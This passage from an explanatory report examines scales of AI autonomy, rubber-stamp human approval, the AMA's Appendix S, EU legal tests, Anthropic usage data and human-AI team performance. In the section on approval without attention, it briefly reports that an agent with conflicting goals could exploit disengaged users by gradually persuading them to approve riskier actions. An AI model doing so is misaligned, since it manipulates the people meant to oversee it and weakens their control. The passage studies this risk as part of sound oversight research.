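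| 4: Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a decision on a consequential action | Requests for approval; conditions for approval that the user can set |
| 5: Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can only watch its activity log | An emergency off switch |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 is easy to miss. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who can open the draft and rewrite a paragraph. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who may have to ask the agent to rewrite it and may be unable to take over. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. At level 3, it might ask what the report should emphasise, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

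Feng and colleagues used public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025 to place Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their examples at level 5 were research systems, including Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*. These placements reflect how companies had designed the products and give little information about how customers used them.

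Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as the "user", even if that is another AI system. This can mislead anyone who uses the scale to study human work. A translation agent that consulted an AI editor about every paragraph would be at level 3 even if no person took part, although as a replacement for human work it would be almost fully autonomous.

### Testing how much help an agent needs

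To find an agent's level by experiment, Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which someone stands by to help and keeps a record of the help given. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a pass mark.
2. Run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, run it again with a user who does what a level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions.
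4. If it still falls short, add level 3 help, such as advice and preferences. Continue adding involvement until the agent reaches the pass mark.
5. Use the record of the user's involvement in the successful round to assign the level.

Reaching level 1 this way takes five rounds. To save effort, testers can start at the level they expect, then reduce the help if the agent passes or increase it if the agent fails.

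Suppose an agent passes 72 of 100 tasks alone, 84 when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 93 when it may also consult the user. Its level depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Alone: 72 | With approvals: 84 | With consultation: 93 | Level assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Fails | Fails | Passes | 3 |
| 80 | Fails | Passes | Not needed | 4 |
| 70 | Passes | Not needed | Not needed | 5 |

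The agent's model, tools and interface are the same in every row, as is the help available to it. It goes from needing a consultant to needing no one only because the standard changes.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. But their test assigns a level partly by capability, because a better agent reaches the pass mark with less help. The two are compatible if they concern different quantities. The developer decides how much people will be involved when the agent is used, while the test measures how much human involvement the agent needs to reach a given standard. Both quantities are called the autonomy level, even though they can differ.

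They differ most for a system that works alone but performs below the standard. If the translation company set a pass mark of 90 and then let this agent publish everything without review, the agent would test at level 3 while the company ran it at level 5. Someone who knew only the test result might assume that translators were still being consulted. Conversely, a highly capable agent that must get approval before every action would stall in the unassisted round because nobody would answer. The resulting level wouldn't show whether it failed for lack of permission or lack of skill.

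Testers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the three pass rates alongside the level. A company with its own pass mark could then work out the level it needed and see that approvals added 12 passes and consultation another nine. It would also need to know who gave the help, because the system may pass tasks with an expert translator's help that it would fail with an ordinary user's.

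The pass rates are uncertain. For 72 passes in 100 tasks, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 80 per cent, and for 93 passes it runs from about 86 to 97 per cent. So the agent might not reliably meet the 70 per cent mark alone, or the 90 per cent mark with consultation. With results this close to the boundaries, a second set of tasks could easily put the agent at a different level.

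### Shneiderman's objection to the ladder

All these scales arrange systems along a line from human control to machine control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the line misleads designers into believing they must give up human control to get more automation. He says his own earlier textbooks were among the works that repeated this idea. He also quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

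Shneiderman replaces the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. Pacemakers and airbags have high automation and low control, because they must act before a person could. Playing the piano has high control and low automation, and people want it that way. A mousetrap has little of either. He is most interested in systems with a lot of both, such as a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions than she could by hand. He objects that grading the stages of a task, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, still treats full automation as the goal.

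He also describes failures at both extremes. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system, MCAS, that depended on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention MCAS, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also be dangerous, so many jet aircraft prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

Applying a ladder to one task at a time can resolve part of the objection. A photographer with an automatic camera chooses the subject and the moment, and the camera sets the focus and exposure. Photography as a whole has both high automation and high human control, which seem to conflict if it gets a single label. But each of these tasks has a clear place on the ladder, because either the person or the camera has full authority over it.

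It can't answer the objection when a person has controls but seldom uses them. Suppose the translation service publishes thousands of texts without contacting anyone, but an editor can change its instructions, rewrite any page or withdraw a whole batch at any time. Her usual involvement is that of an observer. But in Feng and colleagues' scheme, an observer has only a log and an off switch, while a collaborator can edit the agent's work and take it over. The scheme removes controls as involvement falls, although the technology doesn't require developers to do so. A single number isn't enough to describe a service like this one, so a classifier should record the controls separately.

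Shneiderman argues mostly from examples, which show that high automation and high control can coexist but not how often. Human attention also limits control in a way that better design can't fix. An editor may be able to rewrite any of a thousand texts a day, but she can't read them all. Feng and colleagues point out that intervention may make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

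### Permitted, possible and actual autonomy

Much of the disagreement between scales disappears once three questions are kept apart.

*Permitted autonomy* is what the rules and controls allow the system to do without a person. Hasan and colleagues treat autonomy as this kind of authority, which depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same system can have different levels in different situations. Feng and colleagues propose formalizing it with an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular set of tools in a particular environment, and changing either could invalidate it.

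*Possible autonomy* is what the system could do without a person while still meeting the required standard. The assisted evaluation mainly measures this. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) also treats autonomy as an ability, defining it as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision or correction. It grades supervision on a separate scale. A person "in the loop" influences most or all of the system's decisions, a person "on the loop" watches but usually needn't intervene, and a person "out of the loop" rarely or never watches or intervenes.

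*Actual autonomy* is how much the system does in daily use without a person. Design documents can't show this, but an operator can use usage records to measure how long the system runs between human inputs, how many of its actions someone approves, how long each approval takes and how often anyone interrupts.

For the translation service, the answers might be as follows:

| Kind of autonomy | Product descriptions | Contracts |
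|---|---|---|
| Permitted | May publish without review | An editor must approve each one |
| Possible at the required standard | Can work without review | Needs an editor's corrections |
| Actual | Publishes without review | An editor clicks "approve" without reading |

The product descriptions are not a concern, because all three answers agree. On contracts, the service works more independently than its ability justifies or the company permits. An auditor who looked only at the rules would miss this problem.

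Actual autonomy can also be lower than both permitted and possible autonomy. This happens when editors retranslate every product description out of habit, and the company then pays for work it may not need.

### Approval without attention

Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for level 4 agents, since disengaged users may approve things they didn't mean to. An agent with goals that conflict with the user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. They also question how much protection a single approval gives. In their example, one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so only after a user gives a simple approval. The second might pass a safety test that the first fails, though the risks are similar if the user would always approve.

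Sometimes a reviewer has too much work to check everything properly. Suppose an editor must approve 400 texts in an eight-hour day, and reading one properly takes five minutes. She can properly read at most 96 of them, or 24 per cent. The other 304 go out without a proper reading, even if the company's procedures require one.

If the software makes *E* serious errors a day, the editor properly reads a share *r* of the texts, and she catches a share *c* of the errors in those she reads, then *E*(1 − *rc*) errors reach customers each day. With one error in every 50 texts, *E* is 8. Even if she catches every error in the texts she reads, about six of the eight get through when she picks texts at random. She would do better if she could tell which texts were risky, or if she could spot some errors with a quick look. The service is nominally at level 4, with a person approving every text, but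 for about three quarters of its output it works much like a system that nobody checks.

The same gap can be deadly in driving. Shneiderman discusses a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, after which the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised adding automation "because we can" without enough thought for the human element. He argues that the name "Autopilot" suggested more capability than the system had, and that the design let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention. Under SAE's rule, an inattentive driver is still the driver. That rule makes sense for stating what a design requires of people, but the resulting level can't show whether they do it.

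Approval rates are a poor way to detect whether people are approving work without checking it. If one text in 50 contains a serious error, an editor who catches every error approves 98 per cent of the texts, and an editor who reads nothing approves 100 per cent. A low number of interruptions is just as ambiguous, because the work may be good or nobody may be watching. Time per approval is more informative, at least when it is too short for anyone to have read the text.

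The company can test her review more directly by planting known errors in the queue, counting how many she stops, and removing the rest before publication. If the editor approves 38 of 50 planted errors, her review catches 24 per cent of them. The company can then reduce the number of texts she approves, or accept that most texts have no effective human check and judge the software by what it can do alone.

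## Deciding whether the system assists people or replaces them

An editor who approves every machine-translated contract without reading it takes part in the process, but she doesn't interpret or complete the software's work. The software has in practice replaced human translation of those contracts, even though its role under the company's rules is to assist her. Whether a system assists or replaces people therefore depends on what they do with its output, and especially on whether anyone uses their own judgement before the output takes effect.

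The clearest working scheme for deciding this comes from American medical billing, where insurers need to know whose work they are paying for.

### The medical billing scheme

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes that US doctors use to describe their services and insurers use to track and pay for them. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the codes describe physicians' work, whose value depends on factors such as time, skill, judgement and stress. Those factors don't suit a service that software partly performs, so the panel that maintains the codes added Appendix S, a classification of medical AI that took effect in January 2022.

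The AMA's current *CPT Appendix S* classifies software by its output and that output's role in care, regardless of the method that produces it. A simple formula and a large neural network that produce the same risk score therefore belong in the same category. In the table, "physician" includes other qualified health professionals.

| Category | What the software produces | What the physician does |
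|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no new score and no conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A score, index or classification that differs in kind from the input, with no independent conclusion | Uses the result in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A diagnosis or a recommendation for treatment | Decides whether to implement or reject it |
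| Autonomous, Level II | A decision about care that will take effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts by itself | Reviews how the software performs and intervenes if necessary |

Frank and colleagues give an example of each category. Computer-aided detection is assistive because it points out things in an image that a physician might otherwise miss, and she does the rest of the work. Software that uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through a coronary artery is augmentative because physicians can use the estimate directly to plan care. Software that examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, is autonomous because it interprets the image and reports its own conclusion.

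The autonomous levels largely overlap with the upper part of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Level I corresponds roughly to their levels 4 and 5, where nothing happens until a person agrees. Level II is close to their level 6, where a person has a limited time to veto an action, and Level III begins at about their level 7.

The category names can mislead people who know the words from elsewhere. The AMA calls software augmentative if it calculates a risk score that a physician must interpret, though most people would say that it assists her. The AMA describes only assistive outputs as improving physicians' accuracy, precision and agreement with one another, so "augmentative" doesn't mean that physicians do better with the software than without it.

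If a physician would otherwise have read a retinal image, software that reads it has replaced her in that task, even if she still decides on the treatment. Frank and colleagues' original table specifies that an autonomous service needs no physician to interpret the data and write a report. They also write that the terms are not meant to convey that the physician is being "replaced", and that complex AI output may even give physicians more work. This is reasonable as a statement about the profession, though not about every task.

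### The May 2026 revision

The panel revised Appendix S in May 2026. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, more than four years of applications had shown that applicants and reviewers were unsure how to tell the categories apart, particularly assistive and augmentative. Physicians also wanted to know when they had to interpret and report a result and when the software's output could stand alone.

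The original text sorted software by the work the machine did: assistive software detected data, augmentative software analysed or quantified it, and autonomous software interpreted it. These verbs were a weak test, since nearly all medical software analyses something. The revision refers to "software outputs" instead of machines and defines three terms:

- A *derived parameter* is an output in the form of a quantity or category, such as a score or classification.
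- An output is *clinically meaningful* if documentation shows that it contributes to managing patients.
- *Automatically* describes only how the software gets from input to output. Software can therefore calculate a result automatically without acting on the patient automatically.

An augmentative output must also be more than a sum, an average or a measurement of the input. If physicians already use an equivalent metric, developers should show that the software's result matches it. If the metric is new, they should show that it affects patient management.

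When the panel first considered the scheme in 2021, there was one CPT code for an AI service. The panel has now accepted 43 classified codes for the code years 2021 to 2028, in fields including cardiology, oncology, ophthalmology and insulin dosing. Most AI services enter the code set with temporary codes, which let doctors and insurers collect data on new procedures. The 43 codes are good evidence that people can use the scheme, but weaker evidence that the services work well.

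### Turning the definitions into questions

Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) is a blog post consisting mainly of two essays on the revision, one by ChatGPT and the other by Claude. Both essays object that the AMA supplies definitions in prose but no decision tree. Two developers with similar software could describe it differently and end up in different categories. Claude's essay also suggests that the panel might prefer prose because a fixed tree would commit it to answers in cases it hasn't considered.

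The definitions can still be written as a short series of yes-or-no questions. The order below is one interpretation of the text, and the AMA has not adopted it.

1. Is the output useful in diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or other condition? If not, the software is outside the scheme.
2. Does the software reach its own diagnosis, or recommend or start a specific treatment, with no physician involved at the time? If so, go to question 5.
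3. Does it produce a score, index or classification that is more than a sum, average or measurement of the input? If not, it is *assistive*.
4. Is there documentation that this result contributes to managing patients? If so, the software is *augmentative*. If not, it doesn't yet meet any of the definitions.
5. Will the software start an action unless someone stops it? If not, it is *autonomous, Level I*.
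6. Does a physician have a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it starts? If so, the software is at *Level II*. If not, it is at *Level III*.

The eye examination leaves the sequence at question 5, as Level I, which is where the AMA now lists it according to Claude's essay.

The order of the questions affects the classification. The draft tree in Claude's essay begins with the score and treats any software without one as assistive. The essay includes a problem case, a device that adjusts treatment whenever a raw sensor reading crosses a threshold. The device calculates no score, so the tree would label it assistive even though it acts on the patient by itself. Asking about conclusions and actions first puts the device at Level II or III, which fits much better, though still imperfectly, because the AMA's definition of autonomous software includes deriving a parameter.

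Some software is hard to classify. The AMA lists "risk for" among the phrases that assistive software may use, and "risk scores" among the outputs of augmentative software. A program that reports a 30 per cent risk for heart failure seems to fit both categories. Its classification might then depend on how the developer words the report, which matters to the developer because only the augmentative category requires evidence of clinical meaning.

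The boundary between Levels II and III has a similar problem. Claude's essay describes hypothetical software that sounds an alert and acts 30 seconds later if nobody objects. Whether that is a "reasonable opportunity" surely depends on who can hear the alert. Thirty seconds may be enough for a nurse at the bedside, but not for a doctor who is asleep at home.

### Autonomous does not mean as good as a physician

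None of these answers depends on whether the software is as accurate as a physician. For autonomous software, the AMA wants recommendations to have clinical utility and demonstrated validity, but it doesn't specify which humans to compare the software with or how well it must score against them.

Suppose specialists miss 6 of every 100 cases of diabetic retinopathy and a program misses 12. If the program reads the image and recommends a referral by itself, it belongs at Level I. It could still be useful and valid, for example in a clinic where no specialist is available. A second program that misses only 2 cases in 100 but only marks suspicious spots for a physician to interpret is assistive, even though it finds more disease than the specialists do.

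The scheme is right to keep these matters apart, because it describes services for billing, and other reviews assess safety. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises medical software separately, and a permanent CPT code requires published evidence of safety and effectiveness. But a hospital that treats "autonomous" as a mark of quality has misread the label, which mainly describes who interprets the result.

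### Two legal tests in the European Union

European law has two tests for whether a system assists people or replaces them. The test in the AI Act depends on what the system is intended to do, while the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depends on how a decision about a particular person was reached.

The AI Act lists sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education and credit, in which AI systems normally count as high-risk and carry extra legal duties. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of decisions. At least one of four conditions must hold:

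- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the wording.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating documents that an official will then read.

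A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal characteristics such as work performance, remains high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted in van Kolfschooten, 2024, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*). The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It has exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

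The word "solely" matters because an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An output that is officially advice can therefore count as the decision, depending on how people use it.

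Van Kolfschooten also describes a diagnostic system that classifies medical images and shows the original image to a professional only in borderline cases. She calls it partially automated, which is accurate for the system as a whole. But a professional judges only the borderline images, so a patient with a clear image may get a diagnosis that no professional has considered. This is a handoff, and testing individual decisions can distinguish the two patients' cases, which a single label for the whole system can't do.

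Suppose the translation company uses software to help it hire translators. On a plausible reading, the two tests would apply as follows:

| How the company uses the software | AI Act, Article 6(3) | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| It translates references, and a recruiter reads every file | Exempt, as a preparatory task | Not solely automated |
| It ranks applicants, and a recruiter reads every file and often departs from the ranking | High-risk, because it profiles applicants | Not solely automated |
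| It ranks applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 files and rejects the rest unread | High-risk, for the same reason | Probably solely automated for the applicants whose files nobody read |

The middle row shows why "high-risk" doesn't mean "replacement". The recruiter assesses every applicant herself, so the software only assists her, but the AI Act still regulates it as high-risk because a ranking can influence her. As with Appendix S, neither test depends on how the software's judgement compares with a person's, so an excellent ranking program and a poor one would be in the same row.

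### Classifying by observed use

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, starts from real conversations rather than a product's purpose. Claude sorts samples of these conversations into five types of interaction, which Anthropic then combines into two groups, automation and augmentation.

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
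| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

In chat, augmentation and automation are close to equal, and the balance has shifted back and forth. Augmentation made up 56 per cent of conversations in January 2025 and automation 41 per cent, but automation had overtaken augmentation by August. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) put augmentation at 52 per cent and automation at 45 per cent for November 2025, and suggested that new product features might explain the reversal. Stacked Stories, a personal blog that analyses Anthropic's data releases, calculates that augmentation was at 52.8 per cent in the March 2026 release, which covers February.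 Task iteration accounted for 25.6 per cent of conversations, learning for 22.4 per cent and validation for 4.9 per cent.

Automation is more common when companies connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface, or API, than when people use chat. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of API use was automated, compared with about half of chat use. The 77 per cent figure is probably too high now, because Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation in the API data had fallen sharply by February. The main text of that report gave no new percentage, but Anthropic still described API workflows as far more likely than chat to be directive.

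The API figures are hard to interpret because each record is a single request and response, which may come from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, splits one job into many requests. The automation share could therefore change because programs divide up their work differently, even if what people do stays the same.

The grouping also separates activities that overlap. If a user has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone, that is a feedback loop, which counts as automation. If the user goes through several drafts with Claude, that is task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The totals for the two groups are only a few percentage points apart, so classifying such conversations slightly differently could change which group is larger.

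The index scores autonomy separately, from 1 to 5, according to how much Claude decides for itself. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but involves little autonomy, because the source text largely determines the answer. Autonomy in this sense is closer to what Simmler and Frischknecht call technical autonomy than to the absence of human involvement.

The index's best evidence that a system's role depends on its deployment is a comparison of products. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, its product for office tasks. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code still had the higher autonomy score when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so the difference is not fully explained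 by Claude Code users choosing the most capable models more often.

Conversation records don't show what people do with the output afterwards. Someone might make a one-line request for a translation, then spend an hour rewriting the result in another program. The index would count that as automation, even though a person redid the work. It would count a learning conversation as augmentation, even if the conversation replaced a lesson with a paid tutor. Anthropic acknowledges that the economic effect depends on how often these conversations displace or support work that people would otherwise do. The index measures how people interact with Claude, which is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether a system assists people or replaces them.

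### How a tool that only assists can replace two jobs

All the tests so far apply to a task, a decision or a conversation. The verdict can change when the unit is a department.

Suppose ten customer service agents each answer 40 enquiries a day, or 400 in total. The company gives them a tool that drafts replies. The agents still read, correct and send every reply, but each can now answer 50 enquiries a day, so the company needs only 400 / 50 = 8 agents for the same workload. The tool assists the agents without making their decisions, yet it has removed the need for two jobs.

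In general, if each of *n* workers becomes faster by a fraction *g*, the old workload needs *n*/(1 + *g*) workers. The result is sensitive to the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| Each agent answers 25 per cent more enquiries, and the workload stays the same | 8 |
| The workload also grows by 25 per cent | 10 |
| The tool speeds up only the 60 per cent of the job spent on replies | 8.8 |

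In the last row, the old workload takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.25 = 0.88 of the time it used to. The 40 per cent of the job that the system doesn't speed up, such as telephone calls, limits the saving however good the drafts are.

Instead of dismissing anyone, the company could wait for two agents to leave and not replace them. The effect would then appear in its hiring figures. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly found that people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviews can't show how much of the reduction AI caused, and companies that use Claude aren't typical of all employers.

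Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that as staff adopted AI agents, the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per sales representative, while junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. The number of junior hires may not have fallen, since total hiring could have grown. They also found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. An employee with that much to read may officially be assisted by her agents but, like the translation editor, be unable to check most of what they produce.

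Software can also change a job without eliminating it, by taking over some of its tasks. Anthropic's January report estimates what would remain of various jobs without the tasks that people already use Claude for. Travel agents would no longer plan complicated trips but would keep routine work such as issuing tickets and collecting payments, so their job would need less skill. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations, so their job would need more.

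Counting the tasks AI can do isn't enough to predict these effects. Claude covers only two of the nine tasks in the standard description of data entry work, but one of them, entering data from source documents, takes up most of the day. Tasks left to people can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic estimates that current uses of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade, but only 0.7 to 0.9 points if a job's tasks depend heavily on one another. It cites an argument by Gans and Goldfarb that workers' income may even rise in such jobs, because the tasks AI can't do become more valuable, at least until AI can do the whole job.

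### Whether to keep the two-way split

Critics have good reasons to want to drop the distinction between assisting people and replacing them, or augmentation and automation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* calls it vague, and the schemes above support that criticism because they define augmentation differently. For the AMA, an augmentative output is a certain kind of score. For Anthropic, augmentation is a collaborative style of conversation. Economists such as Brynjolfsson use the word for technology that extends what people can do. A tool could meet one of these definitions and fail the others, and meeting any of them doesn't show that people perform better with the tool. Showing that requires an experiment that measures how people and the tool perform together.

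The distinction is also a poor guide to who benefits. Brynjolfsson hopes that augmentation will protect workers' bargaining power, but the customer service tool augments all ten agents and still leaves two of them unneeded. Conversely, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage and found that those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This is weak evidence that automation is good for workers, because people who already like AI may delegate more to it, and a survey of active users would probably miss many who had lost work because of AI. But it is a reason not to assume that automation is harmful.

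A third complaint is that two categories can't describe a mixed system. The diagnostic program that refers borderline images to a professional replaces her on the rest, so neither label fits all of its work.

The argument for keeping the distinction between assisting and replacing people is that people make decisions that depend on it. A physician needs to know whether she must read the scan. An insurer needs to know whether it is paying for her interpretation or the software's, and a rejected applicant may have legal rights that depend on whether anyone considered her file. They would still need answers if the classification used different words. The distinction also determines whether a person could catch an error before it harms someone, which matters a great deal when a company considers replacing people with a less capable system.

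As in the Amazon warehouse, the objections are much weaker when the label applies to a single step. An observer can find out whether a person reads the output, how often she changes it, and whether she has the time and authority to reject it. For a handoff, the observer can report a proportion instead of a single label. If the translation service publishes 900 texts by itself and sends 100 contracts to translators who properly revise them, it assists with a tenth of the texts. It replaces translators on the other 900 only if people would otherwise have translated them.

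It makes sense to apply the distinction between assisting and replacing people only to tasks, and to report the effect on jobs separately. A record for the customer service tool would state that agents complete every reply and that the department now needs eight people instead of ten. A manager who reported only the first fact would mislead the two agents whose jobs are at risk.

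## Whether relative ability should decide the role

A company may follow the rule that a new system should assist people if it performs below human level and replace them if it performs above it. Experiments can test this rule by measuring how well people alone, the system alone, and people using the system do the same task. If the rule is right, people should do better with a weaker system than without it, and a stronger system should do better on its own than with people involved.

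### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that included all three measurements. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many of them tested several arrangements or used several measures.

An effect size makes results measured on different scales comparable. The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, reduced slightly to correct for small samples. For example, if translators average 70 points alone and 74 with software, and the standard deviation is 8, *g* is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

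On average, people working with a system did better than people alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was stronger alone, the people or the system (synergy, *g* = −0.23).

The average for synergy combines a gain where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) with a loss where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). This split supports the rule less strongly than it appears to, because in more than 95 per cent of the arrangements a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The losses show that people often made poor use of a stronger AI's advice, but not that they had nothing to contribute or that a different arrangement would also have failed.

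Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two figures is statistically significant.

### The October 2026 update

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, screen them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used to measure synergy, because most researchers hadn't tested the AI alone.

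The overall pattern therefore held in a nearly new set of studies, but support for the rule weakened. People using AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger. When people are stronger, synergy is also measured against people alone, so augmentation and synergy are the same comparison. The update therefore gives less reason than the 2024 analysis did to expect a gain from a weaker AI.

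In the experiments covered by the update, augmentation was larger when the AI explained its output and smaller when the participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Both augmentation and synergy were larger when people and the AI divided the work between them.

These findings are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. The features also overlap. For example, the AI outperformed people mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options, so it is hard to tell whether its better performance or the type of task explains the larger augmentation.

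The averages are also a poor guide to any particular workplace, because more than 90 per cent of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the synergy loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

Automated extraction can introduce errors. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is encouraging, but the samples were small, and two AI models can make the same mistake.

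### How a stronger AI can help people more and still do better alone

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe in the 2024 analysis, shows how a stronger AI produces more augmentation but negative synergy. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both of the tasks below, which used the same interface and pool of participants.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better of the two |
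|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On hotel reviews, the AI scored 18 points higher than people working alone. With its advice, people gained only 14 points, which left them 4 points below the AI alone. In general, when the AI is stronger, the gain of people with AI over the better of the two alone equals their gain over people alone minus the AI's lead. A stronger AI gives people more to gain from its advice, but it also raises the score they have to beat.

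The shortfall can be much larger. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 74 per cent on diagnostic reasoning without the language model GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

A strong system can therefore easily meet the standard of augmentation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve just by always following a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why they are involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it.

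### Why a weaker AI can help

With birds, by contrast, people gained nine points from an AI that was worse than they were. This can happen because an AI that is worse on average may still be right about some of the cases the person gets wrong.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and an AI does so 75 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of questions. The rest of the first column below follows the same way. The second column assumes their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so they tend to get the same questions wrong.

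| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 687 |
| Only the person right | 200 | 113 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 63 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 137 |

If their errors are independent, the person and the AI disagree on 35 per cent of questions. If the pair picks the right answer in a share *q* of those disagreements, its accuracy is 0.60 + 0.35*q*. To beat the person's 80 per cent, *q* must be more than 0.20/0.35, or about 57 per cent. Tossing a coin would give the pair 77.5 per cent, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Picking the right answer in every disagreement would give it 95 per cent, because both are wrong on the other 5 per cent of questions.

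Correlated errors make it harder for the person to gain from the AI. With a correlation of 0.5, disagreement falls to about 18 per cent of questions, and the person is right in a larger share of those disagreements. The share she must settle correctly to match her accuracy alone therefore rises to about 64 per cent. The highest accuracy the two could reach together falls to about 86 per cent. At a correlation of about 0.87, the AI would be wrong every time the person was, so she could gain nothing from it.

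The second column uses a formula from *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). If the person's error rate is *e*, the AI's is *f* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of questions that both get wrong is *ef* + *ρ*√(*e*(1 − *e*)*f*(1 − *f*)).

Guo and colleagues also derive a threshold for the correlation, above which no way of combining two partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. They tested it on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which could be chance. However, their simple formula for the threshold is accurate only for partners who do little better than guessing. For the 80 and 75 per cent pair it gives 2.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so a company couldn't use the formula to decide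 whether to keep such an AI.

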